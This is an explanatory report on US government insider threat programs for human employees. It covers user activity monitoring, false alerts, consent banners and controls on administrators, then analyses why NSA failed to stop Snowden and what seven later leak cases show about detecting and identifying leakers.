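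The best argument for combining monitoring with other records is that it can reduce false alerts. If only 1 in 100 innocent people who set off an alert also had an unexplained foreign trip on file, requiring both signs would reduce 25,000 false alerts to 250. The reduction would be smaller if the signs had a common innocent cause, such as a new assignment that involved more printing and more travel. The agency would also miss any real case in which the employee had no such trip on file.

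False alarms affect employees too. If they fell evenly and at random across the workforce in this example, about 22 percent of innocent users would set off at least one alert during the year. Most would probably never know. But an analyst clearing an alert may look at the person's screenshots, messages or personnel file, so the people individually scrutinized would far outnumber the suspects.

### When one agency uses another's network

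The National Insider Threat Task Force calls an agency an owner if it runs a network for itself, a provider if it runs one for others, and a subscriber if it uses someone else's. Owners and providers control the machines and install the monitoring, so a subscriber depends on its written agreement with the provider.

Activity records are hard to interpret when one agency uses another's network, because the provider holds the records while the subscriber knows the employees. Suppose a Treasury analyst prints 300 pages at 2 a.m. on a classified network that the Pentagon runs, and the Pentagon's software records it. The Pentagon's staff may not know that a sanctions deadline falls that morning. Treasury knows about the deadline but cannot see the printing unless the Pentagon reports it.

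A thorough agreement lets the subscriber refine the triggers or ask for closer observation of someone. Some providers let subscribers' analysts log in and review the results themselves, and the guide favors giving them as much direct access as possible. Some subscribers also send the provider information about threats and employee behavior. This can improve detection, but a second agency then learns about an employee's troubles.

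When someone uses several networks, each one may hold only part of the pattern of their activity. More mature programs copy monitoring data from different networks into one protected place and analyze it together. Monitoring data should carry the highest classification of the material it came from, so the combined store needs matching protection.

### Consent and login banners

The Minimum Standards require banners, and the National Insider Threat Task Force expects these banners to tell users that the government owns the network, that they have no expectation of privacy on it, and that by using it they consent to monitoring. The agreement that cleared employees sign also covers portable devices. Its wording must withstand scrutiny in a criminal case, and the program must be able to verify that every cleared employee has signed it.

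The Department of Defense's *Standard Mandatory Notice and Consent Provision* states that the government "routinely intercepts and monitors" communications on its systems for purposes that include testing and defending the network and investigating misconduct, crime and espionage. The department's *DTM-08-060* (2008) requires a banner that blocks the computer until the user clicks "OK". Consent is therefore a condition of using the computer, and probably of doing the job.

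A login notice from the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, says that using the system is not consent to investigative searching or monitoring of privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists or clergy. This limit is hard to honor because a keystroke recorder may capture a message to a lawyer before anyone has determined that it is privileged. The protection therefore depends heavily on how the agency filters its records and who may open them.

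### Unclassified networks

The Minimum Standards require banners and consent on unclassified networks, but not user activity monitoring. An employee who clicks through the same warning on a classified and an unclassified computer may therefore be closely monitored on the classified one but subject only to ordinary logging on the other.

Directive 504 goes somewhat further than the standards. According to the 2024 guide, it requires user activity monitoring on all "national security systems", which include unclassified systems with information related to weapons or military operations. That would cover some unclassified Pentagon systems, but usually not an ordinary office network at a civilian agency.

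In August 2023 the Department of Defense's intelligence and security office issued a memorandum on the "stand-down" of user activity monitoring on the department's main unclassified network. The department's December 2024 instruction replaced that memorandum and requires components to use user activity monitoring on classified systems, including contractors' authorized systems. On unclassified systems, components are to use "cyber monitoring capabilities" according to their own priorities and risk assessments.

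A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Insider threat detection* (2025), requires the Pentagon to have a program that detects unauthorized access to classified information and to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material the government protects without classifying. The program must include centralized monitoring of external ports and electronic auditing of unusual user activity. Congress first passed this language in 2011, after Manning's leak, and moved it into the permanent code in December 2025. The law requires less than the directive, because logging what passes through a port does not involve recording keystrokes.

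### Who watches the administrators and analysts

The people who install and maintain the monitoring are best able to defeat it. A system administrator may be able to disable an agent, delete a log or read a colleague's files. Edward Snowden, who took National Security Agency files in 2013, had administrator privileges. In 2014, a White House memorandum ordered fixes to classified networks, including measures against the particular risks posed by privileged users.

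The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to keep their monitoring plans from information technology staff, classify the plans, and put those staff under additional monitoring. Small programs cannot always separate these staff from the monitoring team, and some borrow them to run the monitoring. Borrowed employees are supposed to report to the insider threat program and not share what they learn with their usual colleagues.

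The Pentagon's 2024 instruction gives the insider threat program operational control over the monitoring tools and their configuration, though the program must consult the chief information officer. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Overlays*, a set of technical controls, calls for separating duties, backing up audit data on separate machines and restricting which privileged users can reach that data. An administrator who wanted to erase evidence would then have to tamper with copies on machines that someone else controls. *Insider Threat Overlays* also assumes that nobody can connect to the insider threat program's own systems wirelessly or from outside the local network.

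Even with these measures, the program's analysts have a great deal of power because they can see what an employee typed on a work computer, including messages and details of medical worries and family quarrels. Most agencies make program staff sign nondisclosure agreements that spell out acceptable uses, according to the 2024 guide, and several have supervisors, peers or outside staff review what the analysts look at.

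Another safeguard is pseudonymization, in which an analyst sees a code in place of the username, email address and device name, and learns the person's identity only if the behavior warrants it. This is compatible with the rule on attribution as long as someone else holds the key. It could reduce bias and would make it harder for an analyst to look up a former spouse or a rival. Crosland wrote that the directive leaves pseudonymization optional.

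Crosland based his argument on the May 2025 arrest of Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider threat division. Laatsch allegedly copied top secret material by hand and tried to pass the notes to someone he believed was a foreign agent. Crosland, who sells behavioral analysis, argued that making it mandatory might have revealed Laatsch earlier, but this is conjecture. Copying by hand produces no keystrokes, exports or alerts about external drives. Screen capture would show which documents he had open, but a reviewer would still have to notice that he had no reason to read them.

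## Why the program did not stop Snowden

Edward Snowden copied files from National Security Agency (NSA) networks for most of a year before he left the country with them. He worked for contractors at NSA sites in Hawaii, and until March 2013 he was a system administrator, which made him a privileged user. Newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, 20 months after Obama issued his order on insider threats.

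### Two timetables

The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy* gave each agency 180 days from the policy's "effective date" to establish a program, but does not specify that date. The White House's *Presidential Memorandum* (2012) sent the policy to agencies on November 21, 2012. If the 180 days began that day, they ended on May 20, 2013.

Snowden seems to have left Hawaii one day before the deadline, or earlier still if the policy took effect after November 21. The fullest official account, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), reports that he asked his employer for two weeks' medical leave on May 15 and flew to Hong Kong on May 19. *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013) reports that he boarded the flight on May 20. The difference is probably due to the time zone, since Hong Kong is 18 hours ahead of Hawaii and The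 Guardian's timeline, *Edward Snowden and the NSA files* (2013), lists his arrival on May 20.

| Date | Snowden | The government's insider threat effort |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | On leave from Dell, an NSA contractor | Obama orders agencies to set up programs |
| July 12, 2012 | Begins mass downloads in Hawaii | Obama has not yet issued the policy or the standards |
| November 21, 2012 | Still removing documents | Obama issues both, and the 180 days probably begin |
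| Late March 2013 | Joins another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gains access to more documents | Less than two months remain |
| May 19, 2013 | Flies to Hong Kong | One day remains |
| July 19, 2013 | In a Moscow airport, waiting for asylum | The White House sends agencies a memorandum on complying with the policy |
| 2014 | Living in Russia | The Pentagon, NSA's parent department, issues its own insider threat directive |

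The coincidence explains little, because the copying began before the policy existed, and NSA would have been too late even if it had met the deadline. The House committee dated the first mass downloads to July 12, 2012. The Department of Defense Inspector General put the start of the removals in August 2012. A Reuters story, published in Dawn as *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), dated the first downloads to April 2012.

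The more damaging delay came after the President ordered agencies in October 2011 to build these programs. Intelligence agencies had also known for some time that they were to monitor user activity on all their classified computers, a requirement Reuters listed among the White House's initiatives for them. The Pentagon did not issue its directive until 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Program May Not Be Ready by 2017* predicted that the full system would take several more years.

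NSA did not identify Snowden through monitoring or through his absence from work. His leave ended on Friday, May 31, and Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday. It reported his absence to NSA's security office on June 5, the day the first article based on his leaks appeared. He identified himself as the source on June 9.

### Was the monitoring software running?

The NSA's most up-to-date anti-leak software was probably not running at at least one of the two Hawaii sites where Snowden worked. Reuters reported in October 2013, citing unnamed current and former officials, that the NSA had not installed the software in Hawaii before he took the Booz Allen job. One official said this was mainly because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. A division of the defense company Raytheon made the software, and other government facilities had begun using similar tools.

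An NSA spokeswoman declined to discuss the installation schedule. But Keith Alexander, NSA's director at the time, said that no red flags had gone up and that "the system did not work as it should have", according to Rappler's *NSA Snowden forced tighter security intel techs*. NSA was only then setting up ways to track what its administrators were doing and taking.

The bandwidth explanation is plausible because the problem extended beyond Hawaii. Emptywheel's blog post *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working* quotes a later Reuters story that intelligence agencies had missed an October 1, 2013, deadline from Congress for having such software fully in use, partly because of bandwidth.

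The missing software may not explain the failure, though. Reuters described a new operations center that had opened in January 2012. The House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden spent his year as an administrator in the older facility, an underground complex from the Second World War, because the technical support staff had stayed there. After he moved to Booz Allen, he kept driving twenty minutes from his new desk to the old building after hours to remove documents. Public records do not establish whether the old building had the software.

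It is also uncertain whether the software would have caught Snowden. Reuters described it as designed to spot unauthorized people trying to access or download data, but Snowden was authorized to access much of it. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers, so an alert based on volume would have had to distinguish his unauthorized copying from the transfers he made for work. A technician's backups pose the same problem for any trigger.

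The House committee thought three simpler controls would have done more: automatic detection of the misuse of bulk-download tools, disabled removable-media ports on the machines of staff who did not need them, and a second person's approval for transfers to removable media. It believed these would have "dramatically" reduced what Snowden could take or stopped him altogether. The committee was judging in hindsight, but it was not asking for new technology. The Pentagon had shut off removable media on most SIPRNet machines by March 2011, in response to Manning's leaks. NSA's networks held more sensitive material and still lacked equivalent protection more than a year later.

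### Administrators with too much access

Alexander told the House committee that NSA had "on the order of 1,000 system administrators" with authority comparable to Snowden's in parts of the network, most of them contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Snowden used his privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, including those of people involved in a hiring decision about him.

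The Department of Defense Inspector General later found that NSA had not known how many privileged users it had. Staff had tracked them in a manually updated spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. NSA also had a list of its "data transfer agents", the people it allowed to move data on removable media, but the file had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Without a reliable list of its privileged users, NSA probably could not have watched them closely, even with new software.

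Excess administrator privilege explains only part of the loss, because Snowden stopped being an administrator before he left. At Booz Allen he was an analyst who studied foreign networks to help defend military ones. The House committee found that this job gave him access to more documents, many of which he later removed. Tighter limits on administrators would have reduced the loss of documents he took as an administrator more than the loss of those he reached as an analyst.

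### What the CIA knew

The argument that weak vetting explains the failure to stop Snowden rests on how two agencies treated him. He received his first top secret clearance in 2005 to work as a security guard at a University of Maryland research center. The CIA hired him in 2006 and sent him to Geneva the next year to maintain its systems. According to the House Intelligence Committee, his supervisor there recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior between October 2007 and April 2008. After he flew home against orders for medical appointments, his supervisors recommended that he not return to the post.

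In early 2009 Snowden applied to a company that did technical work for NSA. NSA checked a shared clearance database on March 31, found nothing against him and approved him a week later. The CIA apparently added an entry after that check, and the database did not alert NSA to it. The government has redacted the entry's contents.

In September 2010 Dell, which had bought the company, tried to move Snowden to a CIA job. Because of the entry, the CIA refused to give him access to its information, and Dell had to find him work that needed no clearance. Yet by early 2012 he was administering systems for the NSA again.

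Snowden's routine reinvestigation in 2011 was a chance to identify concerns about him, but the contractor that carried it out never tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. It did not independently check his account of a past security violation, and it found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. The government's counterintelligence office later called the work "incomplete". Before he moved to Hawaii, he took a polygraph test that was inconclusive, then passed a second one.

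This explanation has the firmest documentary support of the competing ones, but it is uncertain whether better vetting would have kept Snowden out. The committee could not tell whether NSA would have acted differently if it had seen the CIA's entry. The public parts of his CIA file describe him as immature and argumentative, which is true of many employees at large technical agencies.

An insider threat hub would at least have had more evidence to work with. By the spring of 2013, Snowden had a CIA record, a reprimand, and a history of chronic lateness, and he had made after-hours visits to a building where he no longer had work. The Minimum Standards entitle programs to these kinds of records. The after-hours visits were the most telling because they had no obvious innocent explanation, but they came only in his last two months, by which time most of the copying may already have happened.

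### Trust and complaints

Colleagues helped Snowden without meaning to. The House committee found that he obtained coworkers' credentials "through misleading means" and that one of them later lost his clearance and resigned. Reuters had reported the same thing in 2013, citing unnamed sources. One source thought he might have persuaded up to 25 people to give him their credentials, according to the ABA Journal's *Reuters* item. Another said NSA had removed a "handful" of them from their assignments. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* suggested that people drop their guard when they believe the agency has already vetted everyone around them.

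Shared credentials made the loss larger, but they probably did not make it possible, since Snowden could already access a great deal with his own. They also weaken the case for relying on monitoring alone, because the records can point to the wrong employee.

The last explanation is that Snowden leaked because he had no safe way to complain. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The House committee asked NSA for evidence of these reports and found none. It did find a 2006 complaint to the CIA's inspector general about how his managers treated him, a visit to an NSA compliance office about a training test he had failed, and an April 2013 question to NSA lawyers about whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. He did not question the legality of surveillance in any of them.

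The committee argued that Snowden had protected channels, including the committee itself. Critics replied that contractors had weak protection from reprisal. The emptywheel blog post *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty* cites a charge by the analyst Patrick Eddington that the same committee had blocked an effort to strengthen that protection in 2012. It is difficult to test whether the lack of a channel explains the leak. By his own account, Snowden objected to surveillance that senior officials had approved, and he had concluded that "you can't wait around for someone else to act". Stronger protection from reprisal might have brought him to an inspector general, but it would not have guaranteed an answer he could accept.

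### The House report and its critics

The House committee released a short summary in September 2016 and a redacted version of the full report that December. The committee called Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator", denied that he was a whistleblower, and concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy. It also challenged his account of his motives. Snowden had called misleading testimony by the Director of National Intelligence in March 2013 his "breaking point", but the mass downloads began eight months earlier. The committee stressed that the downloads followed a reprimand over an angry email exchange. It put the gap at two weeks, although the dates it gave, June 22 and July 12, are nearly three weeks apart.

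The report's evidence is good enough for dates and job titles, many of which come from an NSA timeline, but weak for judging character. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden, his coworkers or his supervisors. They spoke instead to intelligence officials who had read reports of other interviews.

Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received the documents from Snowden, disputed the summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The committee had written that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency, but Gellman had seen the state's record showing that he passed the test in 2004 with 3,550 points, when he needed 2,250. The committee also wrote that he left Army training because of shin splints, but the Army papers Gellman examined recorded stress fractures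 in both legs. In response to the claim that Snowden had doctored a CIA performance review, Gellman wrote that he had demonstrated a security flaw with his supervisor's permission and had changed only how the page displayed. Gellman acknowledged his own part in the disclosures, but he cited records that others could check. The full report mentioned some of this contrary evidence, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

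Snowden did not dispute the reprimand. According to The Washington Times (2016), he wrote that he had reported a critical problem, software updates that were taking field sites offline, and that the rebuke "doesn't say good things" about proper channels. The committee said that he had installed the faulty update himself and then copied a senior executive into an argument about it. Snowden also rejected the claim that he was in contact with Russian intelligence. He said that he may have been a pain to work with, as many technologists are.

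Most of these disputes concern Snowden's character. The critics said much less against the committee's findings about NSA's security, and the inspector general's audit of the same year supports those findings.

### How many documents he took

Snowden is usually said to have taken 1.5 million documents. The House Intelligence Committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls this figure an estimate, while the report itself presents it as fact. The documents came from an internal NSA network and from JWICS, and the total excludes 374,000 blank files. By August 2016, journalists had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the documents, less than a tenth of one percent.

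Intelligence chiefs were less certain than the committee. Gellman quotes Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything Snowden could reach. Alexander said NSA could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". The figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what Snowden copied. How much he took out of the country or gave to journalists is not publicly known.

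Because of this uncertainty, the Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset. Full user activity monitoring is supposed to resolve such uncertainty.

### What the government changed

NITTF's *Maturity Framework* (2018) lists the White House memorandum of July 19, 2013, on compliance with the insider threat policy among the documents that govern these programs. The 2014 memorandum on near-term fixes to classified networks followed. Congress used the annual intelligence authorization acts to give seven agencies until October 1, 2014, to apply the Minimum Standards fully on their top secret networks. It also told the Director of National Intelligence to extend insider threat measures to contractors and their facilities, and to have the clearance database show warning flags in near real time, which addressed the gap between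 the CIA and NSA.

The best-known change was the two-person rule, under which an administrator cannot perform certain sensitive actions alone. Alexander described it to Congress in June 2013 as requiring two people of similar authority and experience to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for maintenance, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. Congress later directed NSA to apply a two-person rule to administrators in the highest tier of access and to some in the tier below. Under such a rule, a lone insider needs an accomplice or a careless partner, but every action it covers also takes up a second skilled person's time.

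In August 2013 Alexander went further and announced that NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent and automating much of their work, according to a Reuters story reposted as Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). Schneier, a security specialist, doubted in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) that this was possible or would improve security. He argued that an agency with so many computers would always need thousands of trusted people to run them.

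These promises became part of Secure the Net, an NSA campaign of 40 initiatives. The director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month NSA told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress also ordered an independent check. The resulting report, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), examined seven privileged-access initiatives, chosen for their higher risk, at four sites.

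The auditors judged two of the seven measures effective. NSA had created tiered administrator access, and it had counted its administrators and removed privileges from some who did not need them. Two more measures were partly in place. NSA required two people for entry to its data centers, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three sites. It had introduced a second authentication step for administrators but had not extended it to all high-risk users.

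The remaining three initiatives had failed, and they were the ones most relevant to the Snowden case. NSA had not fully implemented technology to monitor privileged users, nor had it reduced their number. In 2013 it revoked some of these users' access, made them reapply, and reported a reduction, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number rose steadily afterward. The same thing happened with the people authorized to move data on removable media. NSA compared the new total with an earlier estimate that it could not support, declared the initiative complete in March 2014, and approved more people over the following year.

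The totals are redacted, and "privileged users" is a wider group than system administrators, so outsiders cannot tell how close NSA came to Alexander's 90 percent. The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than assessing specific risks. NSA replied that its progress was "a good news story", that it had moved fast because the threat was urgent, and that no measure could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed on the last point but kept their findings.

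The audit's sample was small, at four sites and seven initiatives, and did not include Hawaii. It still shows that an agency's own count of finished work can be unreliable, since NSA had reported some of the failed initiatives as complete. *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (Savage, 2017) describes how the public learned of this only in June 2017, after The New York Times sued for the audit report. In 2018, a news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list said NSA's inspector general had found that plans for multi-person control of data centers and equipment rooms had still not been carried out.

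## What later leaks and audits show about detection

Auditors could check whether NSA had finished the safeguards it promised after Snowden, but not whether those safeguards would stop the next leaker. Seven cases that came to light between 2016 and 2026 give some evidence on the second question. Comparing them requires distinguishing four things an insider threat program can do.

A program can deter people who are tempted from taking anything. It can detect a person before a loss, meaning before classified information reaches anyone not entitled to see it. After a loss, it can help identify who was responsible. It can also limit the damage by restricting how much one person can take, cutting off access early, or working out what is missing so that others can prepare.

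Success at one of these can hide failure at another. For example, an agency may identify a leaker two days after a newspaper story but still have failed to prevent the leak.

### Losses nobody noticed

Harold Martin held a top secret clearance and worked for at least seven contractors, on assignments at NSA and other agencies. In his 2019 plea agreement he admitted taking government property, including classified material, from the late 1990s until 2016. He continued through Manning's leak, Obama's order and the first years of NSA's reforms after Snowden. The FBI arrested him in August 2016 and found papers and drives in his house, his car and a shed. Prosecutors estimated the digital material at 50 terabytes but did not establish how much of it was classified.

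The tip that led investigators to Harold Martin probably came from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Politico reported in 2019 that Kaspersky had warned NSA about cryptic messages its researchers had received from a Twitter account they linked to Martin. At the time of the warning, investigators were looking for the source of NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had offered for sale. They identified Martin within weeks of the tip. There is no public sign that any agency's own monitoring had flagged him in nearly two decades. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to anyone, and a judge sentenced him to nine years for keeping the documents.

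Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, stole a large part of the center's work in spring 2016. The CIA found out when WikiLeaks announced on March 7, 2017, that it had the files. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry, called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. The public version refers only to "a CIA employee", but FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) connected the inquiry to Schulte, whose first trial had just ended without a verdict on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes.

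The stolen files came from a development network that had no user activity monitoring and no robust audit of its servers. As a result, the task force could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It said that if he had given the data to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the CIA might still not have known. It thought the same was true of most data on the agency's "mission systems", which individual units ran outside the main office network.

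The task force accepted that the center's network had met every CIA requirement at the time, and officials had certified and accredited it. But the Minimum Standards of 2012 already called for monitoring on all classified networks, so the agency's requirements had lagged behind the government's for more than three years. The task force blamed resource choices and "cultural resistance" for the delay in extending monitoring to mission systems. Managers had also focused extra reviews and training on privileged users of the main network, leaving out people with similar privileges elsewhere.

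The center also did a poor job of limiting the damage. Users shared administrator-level passwords, the network lacked effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The center had not prepared for the possibility that its tools would become public. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder holding the final versions of the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. Tighter access to it therefore probably prevented more damage than any monitoring did.

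The task force found that the CIA failed to recognize warning signs about a person or persons at the agency, or to act on them in a coordinated way. It described "seams" between the medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and line managers. Two years earlier, the National Reconnaissance Office (2015), which runs US spy satellites, had audited its own program and described insider risk as a problem for the whole organization, not just for computer security or counterintelligence. The hub that the Minimum Standards call for is meant to close this kind of gap, but the CIA's hub had either not received the warning signs or not put them together.

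### Warnings that stayed in the unit

Jack Teixeira's supervisors had warnings about him. As a junior airman, he maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job that gave him a top secret clearance and access to JWICS. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on the messaging platform Discord. The government seems to have learned of this only in April 2023, when images of the documents spread to larger sites. The FBI arrested him on April 13. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

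Memoranda that prosecutors filed in court describe what Jack Teixeira's Air National Guard unit had seen. In September 2022 a colleague noticed him taking notes on intelligence and putting them in his pocket. In October his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, since his job was to keep the network running. In January 2023 someone again saw him viewing material unrelated to his work, but he kept his access throughout these months.

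The Air Force inspector general counted at least four such incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The inspector general held Teixeira alone responsible for the leak but found that members of his unit had "enabled" it by supervising his access poorly. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. His supervisors did not know he was posting secrets online, which partly excuses them, but his reading of intelligence outside his job was a security concern by itself.

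The inspector general found that a few people who knew more than others about Teixeira's conduct deliberately left out some of what they knew when reporting it, or did not report it, because they thought security officials might overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. This complicates the usual advice to train people to report more, because colleagues who expect a report to end someone's career may keep quiet until they are certain, and by then much of the harm may be done.

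Technical controls at the base were also weak. The inspector general found that nobody monitored what the unit printed, and people on the night shift worked largely unsupervised. It is hard to know whether monitoring would have caught Teixeira sooner, since a technician's network activity can look unusual for legitimate reasons. His superiors could judge this better than software, and they had already concluded that his reading was not part of his work.

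### Tracing a published document

Identification has the best record of the four functions, and it depends heavily on ordinary logs. Reality Winner, an Air Force veteran, joined an NSA contractor in Georgia in February 2017. On May 9 she printed a top secret report on Russian attempts to hack election officials and a voting software supplier, and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. On May 30 a reporter showed the government a copy to ask about it. The FBI arrested her on June 3, two days before the story came out.

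According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the pages of the leaked report suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. NSA checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. Of their work computers, only Reality Winner's showed email contact with the news site that received it. She had apparently asked for a podcast transcript, which would have been poor evidence on its own, but by combining the email and print records, investigators identified her within four days. Winner admitted the leak when agents questioned her and was later sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

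NSA's print log had shown for three weeks that Reality Winner printed the leaked report. A monitoring trigger might have flagged her for opening a report outside her assignment, but printing a single document is ordinary office activity. Investigators recognized the log entry as evidence after they learned from a reporter's inquiry which document to look for.

Print records also matter in the 2026 case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a government contractor in Maryland with a top secret clearance. FBI agent Johnson (2026) alleged in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* that Perez-Lugones printed a top secret report on October 28, 2025, and that The Washington Post quoted from it three days later. One of the report's four bullet points was illegible in his copy, and the article quoted the other three. Four more articles followed, each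 containing information from a report he had opened within the previous week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* lists five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it.

Investigators could compare the bullet points because the employer kept more than a standard print log. The Intercept (2026) quoted the affidavit as saying the company could retrieve copies of the printed documents, not just their names and print times. Keeping copies is closer to user activity monitoring, which preserves content, than to enterprise audit.

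It is less clear what drew attention to Perez-Lugones. ClearanceJobs reported that the company detected his activity and took this as evidence of an active insider risk program. When they announced the indictment, prosecutors did not explain how the case began. The company might have noticed unusual searches or printing, which would be a success for detection, though after the first loss. Or someone might have read the October article and searched the print records for the report it quoted, as NSA did with Winner.

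The alleged leaks continued while investigators watched the suspect. On January 7 they saw him leave work with a page of notes and drive home. The next day they saw him printing at his desk, and he allegedly sent the reporter photographs of classified documents before agents stopped him at his house that evening. The Post published some of that information on January 9. Cutting off his access a day or two earlier might have prevented the last disclosure, but it would also have warned him and might have weakened the evidence.

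In a second case from 2026, which involved no printing, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, on October 23. The CIA's director said the arrest followed a referral from the agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Brinksman gave secrets that fell outside his duties to a romantic partner, and that the partner published them on Substack, a newsletter platform.

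Investigators identified Brinksman by elimination, according to the FBI affidavit summarized in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Five articles matched five classified reports that Brinksman had opened between March and October. No more than six people had visited the newsletter from the government facility in those months. Among them, investigators identified only Brinksman as having opened all five reports and viewed all five articles. They also used phone records, building records and emails.

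A made-up example shows the strength of this method and its weakness. Suppose 20,000 people can search a database, and 1,000 of them open each of five leaked reports. If they picked their reading at random, the chance that a given person had opened all five would be

(1,000 ÷ 20,000)⁵ = 1 in 3.2 million

and the investigators would almost certainly be left with the leaker alone. But people do not read at random. If the reports all concerned the Middle East, several dozen analysts who cover the region might have opened every one of them for work. The method is therefore strongest against someone who reads outside his duties, as Brinksman allegedly did, and weaker against a specialist who leaks from her own field. It also gets more powerful with each leak, so it works best when the damage is already large.

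The database presumably logged the first time Brinksman opened such a report, in March. To act on that record then, the CIA would have needed a usable description of what his job required and a reason to single out his case from the many others in which somebody opened a report out of curiosity.

### The insider threat office's own employee

The clearest example of detection before a loss is the case of Nathan Laatsch, an information technology specialist with a top secret clearance who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and worked in its Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he sent an email offering classified information to a friendly foreign government, because he objected to the Trump administration. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, the FBI began its operation that month after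 receiving a tip.

ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that Laatsch had attached photographs of his government identification cards with his name and face blacked out, but other details on one card identified him. An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as a representative of the foreign country. On May 1, Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, holding nine typed documents with information marked up to top secret. The FBI collected the drive and arrested him on May 29 after another drop. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and a judge will sentence him on January 27, 2027.

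DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that the FBI set up the drops to intercept the material, so the documents went to the FBI instead of a foreign government. Investigators learned of the plan before the secrets reached an outsider, and they controlled where the secrets went.

The FBI detected Laatsch mostly because of the tip and his carelessness with his identification card. Cameras at the agency recorded him copying notes at his desk starting on April 15, weeks after the FBI began investigating him. No public document indicates that the agency's routine monitoring prompted the investigation. If he had approached a government with no interest in helping the United States, the FBI might not have received a tip.

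### Comparing the cases

The table measures time from the first known removal of material to the first sign that officials knew of a problem. The entries for Perez-Lugones and Brinksman are based on the government's allegations.

| Person | Access | Time to detection | What raised the alarm | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | NSA contractor | Nearly 20 years | Probably a tip from Kaspersky | Identification, after the tip |
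| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | About a year | WikiLeaks' announcement | Identification; better protection for one folder limited the damage |
| Reality Winner | NSA contractor | Three weeks | A reporter's inquiry | Identification, in four days |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard network technician | More than a year, though colleagues saw warning signs earlier | Documents spreading online | Identification |
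| Nathan Laatsch | Technician in an insider threat office | Before any material reached an outsider | A tip about his own offer | Detection before loss; the FBI limited the damage |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | Contractor's system administrator | At most ten weeks | Unclear, possibly his employer | Identification; the arrest ended the leaks |
| Ian Brinksman | CIA contractor's software developer | At most seven months | Unclear; the CIA referred the case | Identification |

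Investigators eventually identified the person in all seven cases, which is unsurprising because a case without a suspect rarely leads to a prosecution. No public evidence shows that user activity monitoring prevented the first loss in any of them. In at least four, the warning came from outside the agency that held the secrets.

Teixeira, Laatsch and Perez-Lugones were technicians, like Snowden, and maintained systems that carried intelligence they did not need to read. Their cases support the government's emphasis on privileged users, although Winner did her damage with an ordinary account and a few sheets of paper.

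The cases give much less support to the most intrusive kinds of monitoring than to the cheaper ones. In prosecutors' accounts, investigators relied mostly on print logs, database logs and building records, and recorded keystrokes and screenshots are hardly mentioned. Secrecy may partly explain this, since agencies have good reason not to reveal in court what their monitoring can capture. The Schulte case also supports recording more, because with better records the CIA could at least have learned what it had lost.

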